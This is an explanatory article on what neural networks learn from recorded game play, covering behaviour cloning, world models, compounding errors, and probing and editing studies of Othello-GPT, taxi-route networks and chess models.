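# What AI models learn from large records of expert play

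## What a record of play contains and what a model can learn from it

Recorded play is a log of games. A board game log lists the moves in order, and a video game log holds the screen frames and the buttons pressed at each one. The demonstrator is the human or bot that produced the log. Machine-learning researchers train neural networks on such logs to predict the next entry from the game so far. That entry, which may be a move, a button press or a video frame, is called the label. Nobody tells the network the rules, the score, how strong the players were or what they were trying to do. Networks sometimes learn much of this anyway, and sometimes learn much less than you would expect from their prediction scores.

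Records of play vary in what they contain. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on Othello games written as lists of squares, with 60 possible symbols and no picture of the board. Experienced players recorded themselves in a range of 3D games for *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026), saving the screen and their keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. After filtering, the dataset contained more than 8,300 hours of play, or around 600 million pairs of image and action. For *MIRA* (2026), Hu, Volhejn and colleagues used 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a kind of football with rocket-powered cars, with one bot driving all four cars and no human players. Their log also contains the exact position and speed of the ball and cars, 120 times a second. The researchers withhold these numbers from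 the network and use them to check what it has learned.

### Two things to predict

At step t, the player observes oₜ and takes action aₜ. The history hₜ contains all observations and actions up to and including oₜ. Two training objectives use the same log.

Behaviour cloning trains the network to maximise log p(aₜ | hₜ), summed over every step. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what the player has seen. World modelling instead maximises log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), which produces a model that predicts what will appear next from the past and the action. The loss at each step is the negative log probability of the true label, so it is largest when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gave the true label a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

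The two fit together neatly. As Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, both are pieces of one joint distribution over actions and future observations:

p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = p(aₜ | hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The left factor describes the demonstrator, and the right factor describes the dynamics, or how the game responds to an action regardless of who takes it. If a beginner replaces a champion, only the left factor changes. One network can learn both factors. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) describes such a model, WHAM, which reads frames and controller actions from the multiplayer game Bleeding Edge as one interleaved sequence and predicts whichever comes next. An inverse dynamics model instead infers an action from the frames before and after it, so it can label video that has no recorded actions.

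A model can do well on one factor without doing well on the other. For example, if a player jumps on every fourth beat of the music, a model can clone that player by counting beats, without representing how high the jump goes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that an internal state sufficient for predicting observations from actions need not be sufficient for predicting the actions, or the reverse. One should therefore ask what a network models before asking whether it "has a world model".

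### Why a narrow label can reward wider knowledge

Suppose a network must predict the next move in a board game with 60 squares, ten of which are legal moves. If it assigns equal probability to every square, its loss is log 60, or 4.1. If it has learned which moves are legal, it can divide the probability among those ten and reduce the loss to 2.3. If it can also infer the player's aim, and that narrows the options to two, the loss falls to 0.7. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so it favours a network that tracks legality and plans, even though the record of play labels neither.

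The strength of the player works in the same way. A log pools many players, so the best prediction is a weighted average over kinds of player k:

p(a | h) = Σₖ p(k | h) · p(a | h, k)

Suppose half the players are strong and take a winning shot 95% of the time, while the weak half take it 35% of the time. If nothing is known about a player, the right prediction is a 65% chance of taking the shot. If the player has already had three such chances and taken them all, the odds that the player is strong are (0.95/0.35)³, or about 20 to 1, and the right prediction rises to 92%. A network that makes this adjustment has in effect estimated the player's strength, even though its data contains no ratings.

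This is just an incentive, and it applies only to facts that change the predicted label, and only when tracking them is easier for the network than using a shortcut that scores as well.

A network can gain three quite different things beyond its labels. It may track hidden state and rules, such as the position of every disc on a board it has never been shown. It may play better than its demonstrators. This can happen when their mistakes differ. If each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake, a clone that always picks the most likely move will find the best one every time, though it will still make any mistake that all the players share. Or it may respond correctly to actions the demonstrators never took, which it must do to be useful as a simulator. Evidence that a network has made one of these gains is weak evidence that it has made the others.

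*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has the dynamics of its environment encoded in its policy. The proof also gives a way to extract them. When the agent is offered a choice between two incompatible goals, its first action shows which has the better chance of success, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probability P of any given transition. If the agent handles sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the estimate is off by at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments the agent only partly observes and to agents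 competent at fewer goals.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not help much with cloned policies, because an ordinary cloned policy takes no goal as input and so cannot be given the choices the theorem relies on. It also assumes broad competence, which training on a log of one player's habits may not produce. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent only at goals one step away, its policy need not determine anything useful about the environment's dynamics.

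### The lamp and the lever

Whether a model can learn from a log how the game responds depends heavily on coverage, which is how much of the range of possible situations and actions the log contains. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps. In 400 of them, a lamp is on, the player pulls a lever, and a gate opens. In the other 600, the lamp is off, the player leaves the lever alone, and the gate stays shut. This log isn't enough to determine whether the lamp, the lever, or both together open the gate.

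| Lamp | Lever | Steps in the log | If the lever opens it | If the lamp opens it | If it takes both | If either will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | pulled | 400 | opens | opens | opens | opens |
| off | left alone | 600 | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| off | pulled | 0 | opens | shut | shut | opens |
| on | left alone | 0 | shut | opens | shut | opens |

All four rules fit every step of the log. They differ only in the rows with no data, where someone breaks the habit. Neither a larger network nor a longer log of the same player helps distinguish them, because even a million steps would fill only the first two rows.

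A little randomness helps. Suppose the player reverses the usual choice at random on 2% of steps. In 1,000 steps, that gives about 20 exceptions, with about 12 pulls when the lamp is off and 8 omissions when it is on. If the lever controls the gate, the gate opens at the 12 pulls and stays shut at the 8 omissions, so the lamp rule is wrong all 20 times. Even if the gate sticks or slips 5% of the time, each exception shifts the odds between the two rules by a factor of 19, and two shift them by a factor of 361. Both kinds of exception are necessary. Pulls with the lamp off provide evidence against the rule that the gate needs both lamp and lever, while omissions with the lamp on provide evidence against the rule that either is enough. The exceptions also need to be random, because if the player pulled with the lamp off only after hearing a bell, the bell could also explain why the gate opened.

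The empty rows are harmless to a clone as long as it keeps to the habit of pulling the lever when the lamp is on, which opens the gate under every rule in the table. They matter to a world model because the person at the controls may pull the lever at any time.

Baltieri and colleagues formalize this. After any history, only some actions have a nonzero chance of occurring in the recorded interaction; for a player who never varies, exactly one does. Their restricted model of the environment returns a failure symbol for every other action, because the interaction does not determine what would follow. Such a model can be much simpler than a full one. In their example, the environment contains a single hidden bit. One action randomizes the bit again, another leaves it unchanged, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. A player who can hold the bit unchanged indefinitely can accumulate unlimited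 evidence about it, so a full model needs infinitely many states. If the player never holds it more than twice in a row, the resulting process has only five states. A network could predict that player's games perfectly and be compact because it leaves out everything the player never did.

Real games are less clear-cut than this example. Exact histories almost never repeat, so a network always has to generalise from similar ones, and it can learn something about a lever in one room from a lever pulled in another. Coverage is a matter of degree, and how far a given network generalises from its data is an empirical question. Hu and colleagues say one limitation of their Rocket League data is that every car follows the same bot's style.

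### How small errors compound

A clone that predicts expert actions well can still play badly. In closed-loop play, the clone controls the game, so its own actions determine what it sees next. One mistake puts it in a position slightly unlike any in the log, where its next prediction is a bit worse, and further mistakes take it further from the positions in the log.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, restates the classical bound from earlier work by two of them. If the clone departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε in situations the demonstrator reached, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the clone's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 10 for a game of 100 steps and 40 for a game of 200. At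 1,000 steps, which take 50 seconds at 20 decisions a second, it reaches 1,000, the maximum possible loss.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the game's length because it may never recover from its first error. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In a game of T steps, a clone that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. For ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 5 steps in a game of 100, but about 368 in a game of 1,000. A clone that recovered after each error would lose an average of one step in the longer game.

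In most games, a single mistake does less damage than that. If the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action while losing at most u, Ross and colleagues show that the loss is at most uTε, with ε now measured on the situations the clone itself reaches. To make that ε small, they proposed DAgger, in which the clone plays, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the positions it reached, and the clone is retrained with those answers added to the data. This requires a demonstrator who is available to answer, so a finished log is not enough. Yue and colleagues used a variant in which a human took over whenever the clone got stuck; these corrections made up less than 1% of their labelled data.

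Another remedy is to add noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, much like the random lever pulls. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this prevents errors from compounding exponentially in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The method doesn't require asking the expert questions later.

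For about a decade many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning from a fixed log was inherently worse than interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. They looked at cloning with the logarithmic loss, the objective given above and the one most people use in practice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

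8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded games, |Π| the number of policies the network could represent, and R the largest total reward a game can give. The length of the game does not appear. Say the logarithm comes to 50 (a toy figure, far too small for a real network) and there are 10,000 games. If a win is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the shortfall is at most 0.04, whether a game lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows with the length of the game, but not with its square.

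This is consistent with the older theorem. Ross and colleagues start from a given error rate per step and work out how much damage it can do. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at any point in a game, and show that this chance is the same whichever of them is playing, so the shift to unfamiliar positions does no extra damage. In their experiments, on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as they lengthened the task.

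This result depends heavily on its conditions, however. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. The demonstrator must be deterministic but need not play well, because the network is compared with the demonstrator rather than with perfect play. When the demonstrator acts partly at random and rewards come at every step, the number of games needed can again grow with the square of the game's length. This exception is a problem for records of many human players, because their choices are effectively random when the network cannot distinguish one player from another.

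Later work has tested the other conditions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that the network can represent the demonstrator. That assumption fails, for instance, when a player's choices depend on the whole game and the network sees only the present moment. Error then grows with the number of steps again, and they proved that no training objective built by adding up per-step losses avoids this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that when actions are continuous, the error of a simple, smooth clone can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps disturbances, unless the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. Board moves and key presses are discrete, so this result does not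 cover them. Mouse movement is continuous, but Yue and colleagues divided it into bins.

World models also compound errors when they generate a long video from their own earlier frames. For this reason, Hu and colleagues train their model on partly noised frames, so that its training includes imperfect input.

### What the tests can show

The easiest test to run is held-out loss, which measures prediction on games kept out of training. A low loss shows that the network has not just memorised its games. But the held-out games usually come from the same players with the same habits, so in the lamp game all four rules would score perfectly. A low loss can also come from causal confusion, where the network predicts an action from something that merely accompanies it. Live play can also differ from the log in ways nobody intended. Yue and colleagues traced part of the gap between good offline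 scores and poor live play to their use of two image-resizing functions, one for training and one for play, whose outputs looked identical to the eye.

Closed-loop play detects all of this because the clone's actions affect the situations it faces next. It measures skill directly and is the natural way to test whether a clone plays better than its demonstrators. But it shows little about how the clone succeeds. A clone that pulls the lever whenever the lamp comes on will open every gate, whether or not it has learned what the lever does.

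To study what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity, such as the contents of one square, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on games it has not seen, the activations contain that information. This doesn't prove that the network learned it in training, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, and a powerful probe can do much of the computing itself. Researchers therefore usually train the same probe on a randomly initialised network and compare the results, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. A network can also contain information without using it. Nor can a probe separate things that always occur together in the data, so one trained to detect "lever pulled" in the lamp game might be detecting the lamp.

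Editing a network's activations can test whether it uses a representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the predicted moves become those that are legal on the altered board, the network was relying on that representation. They had to repeat the edit at successive layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the change and can partly undo it. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, since the network may not use the representation or the edit may have missed another copy of it. A successful edit shows that the network uses its representation of the current state, but not that it could predict how that state would change under an unfamiliar action.

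To test whether a world model has learned how a game responds to new commands, someone has to give it commands unlike the recorded ones and compare the result with the real game under the same commands. Without that comparison, generated video can look convincing even if it ignores the controls. Hu and colleagues use a partial check, in which a second network tries to recover the commanded action from the generated video. This can show that a car turned left when told to, but not whether the ball then bounced off it at the right angle. Any such test also covers only the commands that were tried. A model may correctly show a gate opening after one pull in the dark and still be wrong about what happens when the player pulls twice.

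## Othello: recovering the board from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins. Four of the 64 squares are filled at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves.

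Anyone can tell from a list of moves which squares are full, because discs never leave the board. Their colours are harder to work out because each disc can change colour many times. The obvious way to find a disc's present colour is to replay the game and apply the flipping rule at every move.

Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict the next move would learn to do something equivalent to tracking the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, was a small GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots, with eight layers. At each layer it holds 512 numbers for every move in the list, and it computes a move's numbers at the next layer from the current numbers for that move and all earlier ones. The symbols for the squares were arbitrary, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

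### Tournament games and random games

One copy of the model was trained on tournament games and another on games of random legal moves. The tournament games came from two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games. Four-fifths of these, about 112,000, were used for training. The random set had 20 million games for training and another 3.8 million for testing.

The network trained on tournament games gave an illegal move as its most probable next move at 5.17% of positions in the held-out games. The rate was 0.01% for the network trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

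Memorizing whole games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the random training set. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Random play taught the rules better than expert play, partly because there were nearly 180 times as many random games. Another reason is that every legal move is equally likely in random play, so the network predicts better if it learns exactly which squares are legal. An expert's next move also depends on strategy. If ten moves are legal and strong players only ever choose two of them, a network that predicts those two won't improve by learning whether the other eight are legal. Random play also covers a wider range of positions, including lopsided ones that experts avoid.

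Li and colleagues found signs of this difference inside the two networks. They changed the internal representation of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the random network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the tournament network, many other squares mattered too, as you would expect if it had learned some strategy.

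These two training sets differ in both size and kind, so we can't determine from this comparison how much each difference contributed. Later experiments with taxi routes help separate the two effects.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each move. They tested the probes on positions they had not used in training.

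Their simplest probe was linear, meaning that it could only take weighted sums of the 512 activations. Its error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the network trained on random games, or about one square per board. Its best error rate on the network trained on tournament games was 9.4%, or about six squares per board, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

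The edit then tests whether the network uses this information. Suppose Black is to move, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4. Black can play E4, trapping the white disc. Li and colleagues might now try to turn D4 black inside the network, without touching the list of moves. They let the network compute as far as its fourth layer, and measure the loss L between the probe's output and the target board B′, in which only D4 has changed. They then move the activations x a small step in the direction that reduces this loss:

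x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output and α sets the step size. They repeat the step until the probe classifies D4 as black, and do the same at each later layer. If the network relies on this representation, it should now give E4 little probability, unless another line of discs still makes that move legal.

The researchers scored each edit by counting the legal moves on the altered board, taking that number of the network's most probable moves, and adding up the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board.

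The researchers also tested 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. This is stronger evidence because no training game could have led to those boards, so the network can't have stored the answers. It must compute legality at least partly from the contents of the squares. However, each board differed by only one square from a board the network had just computed, so the test doesn't cover boards that differ by many squares.

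### Mine, yours and empty

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computed the board. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one doesn't fully rule this out, because training might just leave a richer record of the moves for the probe to work from.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the doubt by changing the probe's labels. They labelled each square "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty, instead of black, white or empty. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% using the original colour labels.

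Black and White alternate, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, even if nobody flips it. To identify black discs from this code, a probe must detect "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is to move. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a weighted sum of the disc's label and whose turn it is cannot. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was therefore doing some of the computation itself, mostly converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

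The linear code also makes editing much easier. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer, pointing in the direction for "mine" or "yours", and got 0.10 errors per case. Using the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. They also found a direction for "flipped on this move". Pushing against it changed the predicted moves as expected, though less cleanly, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

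A probe could score highly mostly because many discs keep their original colour and are easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe with a baseline board on which no disc had ever flipped. The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and empty closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so the activations contain the results of the flips. The paper also found that the share of positions in which the model's top choice was a legal move fell from 99.94% to 98.67% straight after a missed turn, which the list of moves does not record.

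Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which looks for a correspondence between two sets of features without any examples of matching items. Ordinary probes are supervised, meaning they are trained with the true board for each example. The 99% is a best case, and it is neither a rate of legal moves nor the share of squares that a typical model gets right. The more useful finding is that models with quite different designs learn similar board features.

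In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour. The directions a probe found for ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the variant's board, so the network had not built a separate board for each game. Another variant was ordinary Othello with the symbols for the squares scrambled. After a single rotation, the network's board directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The network's code therefore describes squares on a board, whichever symbols stand for them.

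### A board made of many small rules

None of this shows how the network computes the board. A short program could do it by going through the moves in order and applying the same flipping rule each time. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in the network trained on random games and found many local rules of thumb instead.

When someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one of these rules shifts the network's estimates of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but if B4 or C4 is "mine", later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues also saw the estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network adds together many unreliable rules.

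The model seems to use a similar collection to find legal moves. Across the board, 1,036 arrangements of discs make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. For about three-quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the middle layers that detects the arrangement almost perfectly, usually along with a few others that permit the same move. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5 percentage points on average and left other moves almost unchanged. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corners are almost never playable early on.

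Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. This happens more often towards the end, when a cruder rule may be enough because few squares are empty and most of them are playable. But when they edited the network's board in 1,000 endgames, the network still averaged only 0.11 errors. It seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

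Several readers who replied to Lin and colleagues argued that a bag of rules is about what one should expect. Replaying a game takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't build each board from the previous one, because a finished board becomes available only after the layers that would need it. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and someone inspecting those checks running in parallel might well conclude that there was no algorithm.

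The heuristics objection weakens the claim that the network has learned a compact set of rules much more than the claim that it represents the board. The successful edits are hard to explain unless later layers use such a representation. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a succinct algorithm operating alongside the heuristics.

How the network computes the board may still affect its reliability, because a collection of local rules can have gaps. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the network's top choice. They also found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish a move onto an occupied square from one that traps nothing or one that would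 be legal only for the opponent. This evidence is correlational, and they leave open whether the network uses these distinctions.

### Two routes to the same board

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still track the state of the game poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on one but not the other.

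They therefore proposed tests that extend further ahead. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The network counts as accepting a move if it gives that move a probability above 1%. The distinction test checks whether the network separates histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal in only one of the two states, and the test's recall is the share of these that the network also accepts only in that state.

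In a third test, the network chooses each move, but with some probability the researchers replace its choice with a random legal move, called a detour. The run counts as valid if the network never chooses an illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to Li and colleagues' two networks and to three networks they had trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The first network learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. The second learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, which imitated traffic. The third learned from random walks through the streets. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

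| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

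I would not put much weight on the tournament network's compression score of zero alone. The test is strict because it samples 30 continuations and fails the pair on a single mismatch, so a network with mismatches in only 5% of continuations would pass about 21% of the time. The test is also a poor fit for human games. Players who reach the same position by different openings may differ in strength or style, so a good predictor of their moves should take the history into account. A network trained on expert games may well also give a legal blunder a probability of less than 1%.

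The detour results are much harder to dismiss, because the test requires only a legal move. If each of 60 moves has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 45% of games contain at least one replacement. The tournament network made an illegal move in 34% of games, so one or two unexpected moves were usually enough to cause an illegal move later. Without replacements, it made no illegal moves, presumably because its own top choices led to familiar sequences of moves.

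The taxi results also suggest that variety in the training routes matters more than quantity. The routes with simulated traffic were chosen in the same way as the plain shortest routes and contained 14 times as much data. The network trained on them was also much larger, but it was only slightly better at distinguishing states and was worse at handling detours. The random walks, which include routes that nobody trying to reach a destination would take, contained less than three times as much data as the traffic routes. With a network of the same size, recall rose from 0.24 to 1.00.

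Even the random-walk network had an imperfect map. It passed the compression test every time when Vafa and colleagues looked one turn ahead, but only half the time when they looked at whole continuations. When they tried to draw the street map implied by its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

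### Learning something new from the same games

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a trained network uses the state of the game when it learns a new task. They assigned each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network further on a small number of labelled games, and examined its answers on other games. If the network generalises from the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer.

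Training on Othello didn't help the transformer, the type of network that Li and colleagues used. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while a transformer never trained on the game scored 0.71. Its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62 with training.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. Networks were also more likely to confuse two boards when the legal moves were the same. This fits the training objective, because two such boards call for the same prediction. The network receives the full list of moves again at the next step, so it doesn't have to store the difference between them.

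Vafa and colleagues' result is compatible with a linear probe recovering 99.6% of the squares, because the two tests measure different things. Nanda and colleagues had millions of labelled games available to find the board directions, while Vafa and colleagues used small datasets to see what the network would generalise from without further guidance. A network can contain the board and use it to find legal moves even if the board isn't the easiest basis for learning something else. The disagreement is also partly about the meaning of "world model". Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, which Othello-GPT has. Vafa and colleagues also require it to carry over to new tasks.

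Their other main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't involve distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

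In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up.

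The network then predicted well, but its method depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly and the force less accurately. With only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse without that law.

This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes and did not repeat the test of learning a new task from a few examples. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in something physicists already know about motion. The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

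## Chess: modelling player strength and playing better than the training games

The Othello network that learned the rules best was trained on random games, in which nobody was trying to win. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network could learn as much from real games, given enough of them. The training set contained 16 million games from the free chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger archive of human Othello games.

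The network reads each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It isn't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Karvonen trained a version with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and another with 16 layers and 50 million. The larger network makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and the smaller one 99.6%. The networks can't be repeating memorised games, because in a random sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

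In the Elo rating system, commonly used in chess, a lead of d points predicts an average score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. The larger network scored 64% against Stockfish, the leading chess engine, at its weakest setting. Karvonen rates that setting at about 1300, which puts the network at roughly 1400. The average rating in its training games was 1690, so the network seems to play worse than the average player it learned from, although ratings from different pools of players are only loosely comparable.

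### Estimating who is playing

As in Othello, linear probes could read the board from the network's activations. They identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's internal board to delete a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41% to 92%.

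Karvonen also trained a probe to read White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The difference is small because most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess is usually close. When the probe only had to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network.

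The network is trained without player ratings, but estimating a player's strength improves its predictions, as in the earlier example of players who take or miss a winning shot. Suppose weak players leave a piece undefended 20% of the time when they have the chance, and strong players 2% of the time. If the network kept predicting strong play from a weak player, its loss would be 0.30 higher on average at each such decision.

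To test whether the network uses its estimate of player strength, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. Adding the resulting vector to the activations should make the network play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table gives the network's score against Stockfish's weakest setting over 5,000 games in each condition.

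| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

A game that begins with twenty random moves looks like one between very weak players, and the rating probe classified 99.4% of these games as weak. The network then seems to predict the bad moves such players would make next. Adding the skill vector raised the larger network's score in these games by a factor of 2.6, so much of its poor play came from imitating weak players rather than from an inability to play better.

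However, the vector may reflect more than skill, because strong and weak players also reach different kinds of positions by turn 25, and the difference between the averages includes this.

### Predicting moves at a chosen rating

Karvonen's network has to infer how strong the players are, whereas the Maia networks, which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built to predict human moves, are given that information. The original Maia was a set of networks, each trained on games from one band of ratings. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) explains that Maia-2 instead uses a single network that takes the rating as input, because separate networks can make inconsistent predictions from one band to the next. Such a network can also be used to estimate a player's strength from how likely their moves are at each rating.

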